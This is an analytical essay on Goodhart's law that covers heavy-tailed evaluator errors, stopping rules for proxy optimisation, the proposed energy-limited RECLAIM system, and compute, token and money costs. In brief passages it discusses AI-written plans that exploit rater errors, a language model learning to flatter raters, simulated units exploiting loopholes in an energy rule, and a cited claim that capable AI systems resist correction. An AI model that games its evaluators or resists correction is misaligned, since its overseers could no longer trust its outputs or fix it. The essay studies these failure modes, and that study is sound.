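Suppose 99% of the available plans are ordinary and worth 1, and the other 1% are dangerous and worth −10. For ordinary plans, the evaluator's error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For dangerous plans, it is +20 with probability 1/401 and −0.05 otherwise. Both errors have a mean of zero and a variance of exactly 1, so the evaluator is unbiased and, as measured by variance, equally precise about both kinds of plan.

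Ordinary plans score 0 or 2. A dangerous plan with a large error scores 10, so it wins whenever it is in the sample. A sample of 100 plans has a 0.25% chance of containing one, and the winner is worth 0.97 on average, better than the 0.89 of a random plan. A sample of 100,000 has a 92% chance, and the winner is worth about −9 on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection on a proxy can lower the average of the true objective, V, without limit. In their example, the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its upper tail is thicker where V is lower.

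A dependence between V and the error is plausible. The motivating example in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is people rating research plans written by an AI. More ambitious plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, so V and the error would both vary more for them. The relationship can also run the other way, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

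Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two specific models. In the first, V and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, and at high scores

expected V ≈ P × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(error) + 2c)

They assume that V has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive, so V still rises without limit. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If V has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so V falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of P. But such a proxy is already negatively correlated with V among ordinary options, so anyone who tested it on a sample of them would probably notice.

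In the second model, V follows an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law and tends to be large when V is small. Selection then drives V towards zero, its lowest possible value, and V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the average V by 4 if the shape parameter b is 3, and by 16 if b is 5, which gives a lighter tail. This happens because large errors come mainly from options with a low V, and with a lighter tail, a given large error requires an even lower V. This is one constructed example, but it shows that a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on V.

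El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system in which the proxy underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the objective had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the objective scored 56,539 on it, while the version that did best on the proxy scored 986 on the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and part of the effect comes from their formula for satisfaction, which makes a perfect recommendation about 100,000 times as satisfying as one that misses by 1.

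A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests averaging many independent evaluations to remove heavy tails, but adds that independence is very hard to achieve. Averaging a few evaluations makes huge errors rarer, but the tail still follows a power law. Taking the median of three works better, because the median is far off only if at least two evaluators make huge errors in the same direction. Neither method helps if all three evaluators make the same mistake.

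### Errors that multiply

Adding an error is an odd model for compute and money. Two data centres can differ severalfold in the energy they use per operation, and two sellers can differ severalfold in what they charge for the same service. It is more natural to write P = V × error, which becomes a sum when we take logarithms:

log P = log V + log error

If the error is a product of many independent factors, such as the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together, its logarithm is a sum of many terms and should be roughly normally distributed, at least away from the extremes.

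We can then reuse the normal model. Suppose log V and log error are independent and normal with equal variance, and one job costs 100 times as much as another by the proxy. In base-10 logarithms it leads by 2. Half of that lead is real, so the expected true lead is 1, which is a factor of ten. In general:

typical true ratio = (proxy ratio)^k, where k = Var(log V) / (Var(log V) + Var(log error))

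If the standard deviation of log error is half that of log V, then k is 0.8 and a hundredfold proxy ratio predicts a true ratio of about 40. If log error instead has twice the standard deviation of log V, then k is 0.2 and the predicted true ratio is only 2.5.

These are medians, and individual comparisons vary a lot. Suppose the variances are equal again and the standard deviation of log V is 0.5, so that true costs typically differ from the median by a factor of about three. In about two thirds of comparisons with a hundredfold proxy ratio, the true ratio lies between 3 and 32. In about 2%, the job that looks 100 times as expensive is the cheaper one.

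The theorems above don't apply to this proxy, even though its error is heavy-tailed on the ordinary scale. They require the gap between P and V to be independent of V, but here the gap is V × (error − 1). Selecting for a higher P keeps raising the typical V. This changes when the same log-normal error is *added* to a V between 0 and 1. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for that case, V first rises with selection, then falls, then rises again. They have no proof and warn that the numerics may be unreliable. The second rise can't last, because a log-normal error is heavy-tailed enough for V to end up back at its average.

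If the error factor always stays between two fixed limits, the distortion bound applies however hard anyone searches. The danger is a heavy tail in the *logarithm* of the error. If an automated search can produce programs that look up stored answers, a bell curve fitted to ordinary programs is useless for predicting what the search will find.

### Features the proxy leaves out

Large errors often occur because the proxy ignores something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model of this by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, increasing any feature uses more of a limited budget, and the proxy increases with every feature it includes.

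Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one weren't, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state couldn't have maximised it.

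In Neth's example, utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest when both features are about 3.32. Someone who maximises x alone reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

In the second world, utility also rises before it falls if the optimiser leaves y alone for as long as it can. It can raise x to 4 while y stays at 2, which brings utility to 6. The budget is then used up, and every further increase in x lowers utility because the loss from y outweighs the gain from x.

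Utility doesn't have to end up low just because the omitted features end up at their minimum. To conclude that it does, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume what Neth calls Compactness, which says that for any level of utility, the states that reach at least this level and that the resource constraint allows form a closed and bounded set, even if we ignore the features' lower limits. This is equivalent to saying that optimising any proxy that omits a feature can push utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

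Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the omitted feature may not be able to fall that far. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, but its utility still rises because y stops at zero. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we compress x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, Compactness fails, yet maximising x leads to the same disappointing state.

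Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than today. The world at (3, 3) meets the condition, but the one at (2, 2) doesn't.

Given the theorem about omitted features, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is still useful, because people can often judge whether it holds without a complete theory of value. A university that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers with no significance would be better than what its departments publish now. Someone who counts FLOPs can ask whether the memory traffic a program adds to save operations could use more energy than the program saves on arithmetic.

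The theorem describes only where the optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. An optimiser that stops partway may have improved the true objective throughout.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues measured how often the true reward first rises and then falls as an agent gets better at maximising a proxy. They used small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending it with the other. They varied the optimisation pressure by training agents to act more or less randomly.

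The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. That share includes small drops and depends on how the proxies were built, some of which were nearly identical to the true reward, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Most of the experiments showed no overoptimisation, but the results show that it can occur with quite ordinary environments and rewards.

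The explanation is geometric. Since a policy's value is a sum of visit counts times rewards, each reward function points in a fixed direction in the space of visit counts. At first the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of what the environment permits and must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further edge forces another turn, after which the proxy gains less per unit of movement.

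This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose a designer knows that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. The agent should stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

If the agent's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its proxy gain is cos φ times the maximum. The true direction could be up to θ further away, so the step might lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ < sin θ. The agent therefore stops when the gain falls below half of the maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 17% if θ is 10 degrees.

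In the experiments this rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as *any* true reward function within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. About four in five experiments had no drop to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward without any benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

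The designer also has to know the angle θ. If θ is larger than assumed, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expensive measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

Neth considers a simpler approach that doesn't use an angle: optimise the proxy while monitoring overall outcomes, and stop optimising or change the proxy when they get worse. In the example that started at (2, 2), this would stop near the peak utility of 6. The approach fails if the damage shows up late, or if something unrelated to the optimisation causes the decline.

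### Does optimisation need a limit?

Some recent papers go further and argue that optimisation of advanced AI must have a limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces a general-purpose AI system that perfectly satisfies its stated objective, and that the stated objective never fully captures what its developers want. Since nobody can write down the true objective, nobody can know the tail of the error. The error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves open, so they consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default". They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation in principle, because nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is.

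I find the premises easier to accept than the conclusion.

Not knowing how heavy an error's tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy, and Maier and colleagues concede that the results on tails cover only specific families of distributions. If the error is independent of V, even a heavy tail only brings V back to its average, so their conclusion also requires large errors to go with bad outcomes. They support this by arguing that capable AI systems tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goal, but that does not follow from Goodhart's law.

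An unknown breaking point also makes it hard to decide where to limit optimisation. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early with a safety margin, or restricting model complexity. But without an estimate of the breaking point, there is nothing to measure the margin from, and a limit could come too late or give up most of the benefit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values achieved by two other agents. The first knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is extremely capable but has an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

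They argue that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with almost any such objective, unless the designer provides an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also claim that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

Much depends on the gap between the baselines. Such a gap is plausible for an agent that can act on the whole world, where most arrangements of matter are useless to people, but much less plausible for a search through programs that sort a list, where the worst outcome is some wasted electricity. It is encouraging that a right amount of capability exists, but a developer would still have to find it.

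Neither argument shows that maximising a proxy must lower the true value. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy reduces x to its minimum, even though x matters, but the result is still the best state, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget. With independent normal errors, the true value V keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Limiting optimisation in these cases would only reduce the true value.

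When someone can measure the objective at all, even at great expense, they can use the proxy to shortlist options and then measure the objective to choose among them. This sacrifices less than limiting the search. In the normal model with equal variances and 1,000 options, choosing by the proxy alone gives an average V of 2.29. Measuring V for the 20 highest-scoring options and picking the best raises the average to about 3.1, close to the 3.24 of a perfect proxy. The same check would expose the dangerous plan that scored 10 and was worth −10. An engineer who uses FLOPs in place of joules can do this, since measuring the energy use of 20 finished programs is laborious but possible, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure everything people want from a general-purpose AI.

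## Alignment through energy limits, with compute counted in place of energy

If nobody can measure everything people want from an AI system, one response is to stop scoring it. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes evolving small computing units in a simulated world where computation uses up energy and only efficient units survive. Zare argues that because this system would have no reward function or human rater, it would have no gap between proxy and intent to exploit. Zare calls the the change in approach the OMEGA shift, from "Optimization and Maximization to Emergence through Generative Autopoiesis" (autopoiesis means self-maintenance), and the proposed system RECLAIM. The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested in experiments.

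### How the energy rule works

Each unit is a small neural network, with 5 to 50 nodes at first, that occupies one cell of a grid. Number sequences, text, waveforms and random noise flow across the grid. At every step, a unit:

1. receives a window of data and compares it with the prediction it made one step earlier;
2. gains energy for predicting accurately with few active nodes;
3. loses energy for the computation it did and for existing;
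4. strengthens the connections it has just used if the computation brought in more energy than it used, and weakens them if not;
5. predicts the next window and sends a compressed output to its neighbours, which can use it as data.

The simulation removes a unit when its energy reaches zero. A unit that has built up enough energy, typically twice its starting amount, can place a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell and give the copy half of its own energy.

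The energy rule is:

new energy = old energy + α × C × data volume − β × K − γ

C = (size of the input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

K increases with the number of active connections and processing steps, and γ is a fixed charge for existing. The researcher sets α, β and γ.

Suppose the input has 20 numbers, α times the data volume is 1, and γ is 2. A unit that predicts perfectly with 5 active nodes gains 20/5 = 4. If its processing uses 0.5 energy, it ends the step with 1.5 more energy than before.

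This energy is a number in the simulation with no fixed relation to joules. Zare doesn't discuss how to measure energy in a real system, whether FLOPs or money could stand in for it, or how accurate a substitute would need to be. The only substitute Zare defends is the node count in C. An ideal measure of compression would use the information that the network's internal state carries about its input, but that information is too hard to compute, so Zare counts active nodes as a "computable proxy".

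### Loopholes in the rule

Zare considers several ways a unit could gain energy without learning much. It could pass its input straight through, but that takes many active nodes. It could memorise a short repeating pattern, but the data at each location drift over time. Or it could shrink to a single node, which maximises the first factor of C. To prevent this, Zare sets γ above what such a unit can gain, arguing that its large prediction error will make the gain negligible.

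This defence fails in the example above. Suppose the inputs are scaled to a variance of 1, as is common. A one-node unit that always guesses the average then has a mean squared error of 1, so it gains 20 × e⁻¹, or about 7.4. It ends the step about 5 ahead and reproduces faster than the unit that predicts perfectly. To eliminate the one-node unit, the researcher must raise γ above 7.4, but that also kills the perfect predictor, which gains only 4.

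More generally, suppose two units process the same volume of data and γ is high enough to eliminate the lazy one. The other unit, with n active nodes, can survive only if its error is lower than the lazy unit's by more than ln n. Here the difference can be at most 1, so no unit with more than two active nodes can survive, however well it predicts.

The researcher could fix this by multiplying the error by a constant. But the constant sets the trade-off between accuracy and a small network, and the researcher would presumably choose it to get the kind of unit they hoped for.

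The rule for counting nodes may have another loophole. A node counts as active only if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which Zare includes to stop units from keeping nodes at negligible values. But unless the simulation also sets the output of nodes below the threshold to zero, a unit could keep one node above it and do most of its computation with nodes just below it, using large weights to amplify their signals.

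### Does an energy limit escape Goodhart's law?

Zare accepts that the energy rule formally plays the role of a fitness function, the score an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which candidates to keep. But Zare claims that the rule acts like gravity, whereas a fitness function measures progress towards a human goal, like a teacher marking an exam. Zare argues that Goodhart's law doesn't apply to the energy rule because the rule isn't a proxy for anything else.

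This is right about one failure. A language model trained on human ratings can learn to flatter the raters, but a RECLAIM unit has no rater. It would also be right if the objective were to use little energy and the simulation charged units for the joules they actually used, because the proxy and the objective would then be the same quantity.

But Zare wants RECLAIM to do more than keep its units alive, and gives as reasons to build it the prediction that it will produce reasoning by analogy, curiosity and a division between fast and slow thinking. Shrinking to one node is a loophole only because of that aim, since a one-node unit that stays alive has done everything the energy rule requires. Zare concedes that the rule may favour memorisation or units that do very little, and leaves it to future experiments to show whether competition between units prevents this.

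RECLAIM also appears to have a reward. In step 4, the energy surplus determines whether a connection gets stronger or weaker, which is what a reward does in reinforcement learning. Zare himself calls this a "generalized reinforcement scheme".

Under the earlier test, even a free and perfect joule meter would not make an efficient unit useful, so the remaining problem is the choice of objective. Zare hopes that a well-designed environment will make harmful behaviour "energetically unsustainable", but harm and energy use are different things. Deleting a file usually takes far less energy than creating it. To make deletion use more energy, a designer would first have to identify it as harmful, which again requires specifying what people want.

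Human judgement also returns when people choose which evolved populations to keep. If they run a hundred simulations and use the one whose outputs they like best, they are selecting for outputs that people like. This selection pressure is much weaker than training on millions of ratings, but it grows with the number of simulations.

### What a computation costs in joules

A simulation that charged for real energy would need to know how much each computation uses. Physics sets only a very low minimum. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called Landauer's limit, which Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) gives it as 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at a room temperature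 of 293 kelvin and notes that an experiment verified it in 2012. Erasing 100 billion random bits would therefore take at least 0.28 nanojoules.

Real chips use far more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collect rough figures for CMOS, the technology of nearly all current chips:

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
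|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 36,000 to 36 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 54 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from DRAM, a computer's main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8 billion |

The multiple for a FLOP is somewhat unfair, since one FLOP involves many bits.

The gap has several causes. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs an energy barrier 10 to 100 times higher than the limit. Conventional circuits also lose most of the energy stored in a transistor as heat each time they discharge it. Wires use energy too, because a chip has to charge them to send a signal, and their capacitance per centimetre hardly falls as chips shrink. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), conventional chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and signal repeaters. Ho and colleagues estimate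 that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. A 4-bit operation would then still use about 75,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit.

The energy needed for the same logical step also depends on the circuit. DRAM stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, while SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, holds it in a loop of transistors. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models both and finds that DRAM, unlike SRAM, uses the least energy when the erasure is as slow as possible. But *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on a DRAM cell whose energy use stayed above the limit however slow the erasure was, because the cell can't start out in thermal equilibrium.

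Even in theory, the heat depends on the machine as well as the program. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, compare two idealised physical versions of the same abstract computer. In the first, the heat depends on how much longer a program is than the shortest program with the same output. In the second, it depends on how much information someone would need to recover the program from its output. Consider a program that spells out a million zeros in full. A much shorter program would do the same job, so the first machine generates about a million times kT ln 2 of heat. The second generates almost none, because the output makes the program easy to reconstruct. (The second machine is a theoretical optimum that real machines can approach but not reach.)

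A machine built for one particular input can generate even less heat. Kolchinsky (2023), in *Generalized Zurek's bound*, notes that for any single input and output, some process generates as little heat as we like. For example, an engineer could build a hard drive's known contents into the device that sets it to all zeros. Kolchinsky proves that losing information in a computation requires some minimum combination of heat, noise in the output and complexity of the process. An energy meter that runs only during the computation doesn't measure that complexity, just as it doesn't measure the work of filling a table of stored answers.

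### Charging for operations or processor time

A real version of RECLAIM would probably not charge for joules. Thousands of units would share a chip, and a power meter on the chip measures only their total. To divide that total between them, the software would have to record something for each unit, such as operations or processor time.

Zare's K is a compute count and, like a FLOP count, it leaves out data movement. Selection would therefore favour a mutation that saves ten operations but adds one read of a 16-bit number from DRAM. By Ho and colleagues' figures, that read uses about as much energy as 500 FLOPs.

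The hardware adds another error. Zare notes that graphics cards are built for dense matrix multiplication, but RECLAIM units have sparse and changing connections. If the software stores a unit's connections as a full matrix, the card also multiplies by the zeros, so a unit that loses half its connections has a lower K but may use just as much electricity.

Processor time avoids some of these errors because it includes the time a program spends waiting for memory. But it counts a second of waiting the same as a second of arithmetic, although the two draw different amounts of power, and the same program can take much longer on one machine than on another. The section on neural network design covers how far operation counts diverge from measured energy in practice.

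This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an artificial world with scarce resources, since any consistent rule for deducting resources creates scarcity. It matters if they also claim that the surviving units are energy-efficient, or that physics rather than a designer selected them, because the designer sets how much the software deducts for every operation.

### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

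Zare cites two earlier systems, Tierra and Avida, as proof that evolution works in software. They also show what can happen when processor time is the scarce resource.

Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which short programs copy themselves within a shared memory. According to an article in the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" gives out computer time uniformly, and a "reaper" removes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It measured its own length and copied itself one instruction at a time. A shorter program therefore needs less processor time to reproduce.

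Parasites soon evolved. These were short programs that lacked much of the code needed to copy themselves, so they found and ran that code in a neighbour. Hosts then evolved immunity to them. In later runs, Ray saw groups of programs that could reproduce only together, and then cheaters that invaded these groups.

The time slicer gave out exactly the processor time it was meant to, so there was no measurement error. The parasites exploited their neighbours' code, and the system did not count this use against them. Ray considered them a success because he wanted to see what would evolve, but someone hoping to breed short, self-sufficient programs would have called them a failure. RECLAIM has a similar loophole, because units can feed on their neighbours' outputs without giving anything in return. Zare welcomes this as the start of a food chain.

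Avida, a later system, has the same basic pressure. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) explains that mutations can change how many instructions a program must execute to reproduce, and that programs that need fewer reproduce faster. Avida also rewards programs for performing logical operations from a list that the experimenters chose. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) explains that whenever a program outputs a number, the system checks it against the results of these operations on the program's inputs, and gives the program extra processor time if it matches one.

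Zare criticises these predefined tasks and says that RECLAIM has none. However, RECLAIM's energy rule rewards predicting data much as Avida rewards performing logical operations, and the researcher picks the data. The difference is one of degree, because prediction is a broader task than Avida's nine logical operations and so allows a wider range of things to evolve, including more disappointing ones.

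Unplanned results are common enough in this field to fill an archive, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Most of the stories had circulated only by word of mouth, and in some of them evolution exposed hidden bugs in the researchers' code. A collection of striking anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but an evolving population tests the rules of its world far more thoroughly than the programmer did, including any rule that deducts simulated energy.

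### When a better fit is worth more

Even if the energy rule works as intended and units learn to predict their data well, what they store may be useless later. *Thermodynamics of Learning* (Sudo, 2026) proves when the memory that best fits the training data is also the most valuable one. Fit is the amount of information a memory holds about the training record. Value is the extra physical work a device can extract on future tasks by reading the memory, compared with the best it could do without it. Information can have this value because Landauer's limit also works in reverse. A device that knows which of two equally likely states a system is in can extract up to kT ln 2 of work from it.

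The rankings by fit and by value match under these conditions:

- There is a single future task, and the training record comes from the system the device will act on.
- The record is a perfect copy of that system's state, and nothing blocks the device from acting on it.
- Neither the record nor the initial memory is correlated with anything else the device can read for free.
- All candidate memories come from updating the same initial memory, by a class of methods that includes exact copying.

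Each stored bit then corresponds to exactly kT ln 2 of energy, or 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so fit preserves ratios as well as order.

Sudo then changes one thing at a time and constructs a device for which the rankings conflict.

A device can store either bit A or bit B, but not both. In training, 90% of tasks use A and the rest use B, so storing A is worth 0.9 bits on average and storing B is worth 0.1. If 90% of future tasks use B instead, the average value of storing A falls from 0.9 bits to 0.1.

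A memory that stores two bits the device can already read elsewhere is worth nothing, even though it has twice the fit of a memory that stores one bit the device can't read elsewhere.

If the training record includes ten bits of random noise, a memory that stores the noise fits the record better than one that stores only the one bit that matters.

**Budget.** One memory holds 80 bits about a system the device can extract work from. Another holds a 20-bit key to a gate with a prize of 100 kT behind it. A device with no energy to invest can't get through the gate without the key, so the key is worth nearly 100 kT, while the 80 bits are worth about 55 kT. A device with a large budget can pay its way through the gate, so the key is worth much less and the 80 bits win, in agreement with fit. (These numbers assume that a constant in the proof, for which Sudo has no proven value, is not too large.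 Whatever its value, some choice of sizes gives the same reversal.)

In each case, undoing the change makes the rankings agree again. The budget example poses a difficulty for a scheme like RECLAIM, because the amount of energy available can determine which of two memories is worth more, even when the task and data stay the same.

These theorems cover small constructed devices, and Sudo doesn't claim that they explain real learning systems. His measure of value also ignores how much computation a device uses. In the cases his theorem covers, rewriting a memory in a more convenient form adds no value, even if it would save the device a million operations. RECLAIM would reward that saving, so his results don't apply directly to a system that charges for operations.

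Sudo also compares how efficiently a device learns with how much of its memory's value survives a change of tasks, and finds no fixed relation. A device can store bit A without wasting any energy and lose all of the memory's value if every later task uses B, while a wasteful device can keep all of it if the tasks stay the same. Similarly, a RECLAIM unit that had learned to predict waveforms on very little energy would lose the value of that learning if people wanted it to read text.

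## Tokens and money as measures of the work a task needs

A developer can measure how hard a task is for a machine by counting steps of computation instead of joules. The objective V is then the least number of steps in which any program produces a correct answer, but the definition has to limit what the program may contain. Without a limit, the measure is nearly useless, because a program that already contains the answer only has to print it.

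### Logical depth and Levin's cost

Charles Bennett published a definition of logical depth in 1988. An output's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs at most s symbols longer than the shortest one that does, where s is a small margin.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a chess endgame table as an example of something deep. The table lists whether each position with only a few pieces is won, drawn or lost. A short program can compute every entry from the rules of chess and optimal play, but it has to run for a very long time. A million random digits aren't deep, because no program that produces them is much shorter than the digits themselves, so the program can simply contain and print them. A million zeros aren't deep either, because a short loop prints them quickly.

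The length limit matters a great deal, as another of Sunehag's examples shows. A checker accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a search procedure tests the strings in order. If n is 20 and the right string comes last, the search takes 1,048,576 tests. If someone supplies the first ten bits, it takes at most 1,024 tests, and if they supply all 20, it takes one.

Leonid Levin's cost, from 1973, sets no limit on length but charges for it:

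Levin's cost = program length in bits + log₂(running time)

The work an output needs is the lowest total over all programs that produce it. In the search, each bit of the hint adds 1 to the program's length and halves the number of tests, which lowers the base-2 logarithm of that number by 1. The total therefore stays at 20 however long the hint is, ignoring the fixed length of the search program. Someone who counted only tests would see a full 20-bit hint as a millionfold saving.

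The logarithm makes sense if we imagine finding a program by flipping coins. A given program of L bits comes up once in 2ᴸ attempts on average. If each attempt runs for T steps, the whole search takes about 2ᴸ × T steps, and Levin's measure is the base-2 logarithm of that number. The logarithm preserves the order of these search times but not their ratios, so an output that scores 21 takes twice as long to find as one that scores 20.

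### Changing the reference machine

Both definitions measure program length on a fixed computer, the reference machine. A general-purpose machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant c. Sunehag shows that, for any margin s of at least c, the depth at margin s on the original machine lies between the depths at margins s + c and s − c on the new one.

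Changing the reference machine can change a task's depth enough to reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose tasks A and B are both searches in which each extra bit of input halves the work, and their depths are 4,096 and 16,384 tests. A different reference machine needs three more bits to describe B's answer, but no more to describe A's. The limit on B's input length then rises by three bits, which can hold a hint that cuts the work by a factor of eight. B's depth falls to 2,048 tests, below A's 4,096.

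Running times depend on the machine too. In one simple system, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1 and, at every step, adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, modulo 2. Simulating this to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates. But most contributions cancel, so the answer is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, modulo 2. Reading those two values takes about a thousand moves on a machine that moves along a tape one cell at a time, but only a handful of steps on a machine that can jump to any cell. The shortcut is faster than simulation on both machines, but by a far larger factor on the second.

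A smaller lead can disappear. A procedure that reads 1,000 cells in a row takes about 1,000 steps on either machine. One that reads 300 cells spaced ten places apart takes 300 steps if the machine can jump, but 3,000 on the tape. Sunehag gives a polynomial bound on the work that an interpreter adds, and notes that this added work can still change which of two procedures needs less. A polynomial overhead can't close the gap between polynomial and exponential running time on large inputs, but it can reverse a 30% difference between two programs.

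### Grasp

Sunehag measures description lengths on one fixed reference machine and counts work in the system being evaluated. A system's grasp of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each work budget, given a fixed limit on the information in its input. One chess engine's grasp dominates another's if the first engine can match every level of play the second reaches without doing more work. An engine with a low grasp may still play well by doing a lot of work, which Sunehag calls grind.

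People who compare commercial language models usually plot performance against tokens or money instead of counting the models' steps. Sunehag calls tokens and money "practical proxies whose relation to counted work depends on the implementation". For example, a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, and two providers can run the same model on different chips.

Tokens also differ in price within a single model. Providers often store the intermediate results for text the model has already read, and charge less when the same text comes up again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the spending, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending.

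An output token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. If a job could consist entirely of either kind, a plain token count would have a distortion of about 50 as a proxy for dollars. Real jobs differ much less in their mix of tokens. The average token was about a quarter cheaper at maximum effort than at low effort, a distortion of only 1.3 between the two settings. This fits the paper's conclusion that tokens and cost are nearly equivalent under a single price list.

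The same tasks can rank differently by cost under different price lists. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that there are pairs of tasks whose order by cost reverses when the ratio of input price to output price crosses a threshold. Suppose one task takes 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, another takes 2,000 and 3,000, and each input token costs one unit. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the first task is cheaper, at 15,000 units against 17,000. If they cost three times as much, the second is cheaper, at 11,000 against 13,000.

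Even with a fixed price list, an assumption about billing can decide a close comparison. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents with and without a semantic layer, which describes what the data mean. For one group of models, the layer multiplied the cost per task by 1.1. Recalculating the cost of the same work with every repeated opening stretch of a prompt billed at the cache price lowered that factor to 0.93.

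The basic agent cost $0.055 per task with the model GLM and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, a factor of about 150. (GLM's figure is an upper bound, because its usage records don't show cached tokens.) It's impossible to tell from the bills how much of that factor comes from computation and how much from the seller's margin.

### What a prompt is worth

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, adapts Levin's cost to language models in order to measure how much a hint contributes to a result. The probability that the model produces the desired output takes the place of program length, and a charge κ(t) for t tokens of thinking takes the place of running time:

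cost = −log₂(probability) + log₂ κ(t)

Pass finds the lowest cost across stopping points t in each run, then takes the median of these costs over many runs. A prompt's value is how much it lowers this median. If a prompt is worth 3 bits, reproducing the output without it typically costs 2³ = 8 times as much.

The result depends on how κ counts thinking. Reading existing text is cheaper per token than generating new text, because a model can read many tokens in parallel. By default, Pass counts each token read as 1 and each token generated as 32. It compares two conventions: the generated-thought convention counts thinking as new text, while the prefix-prefill convention treats the thinking as already available and counts only the reading of it.

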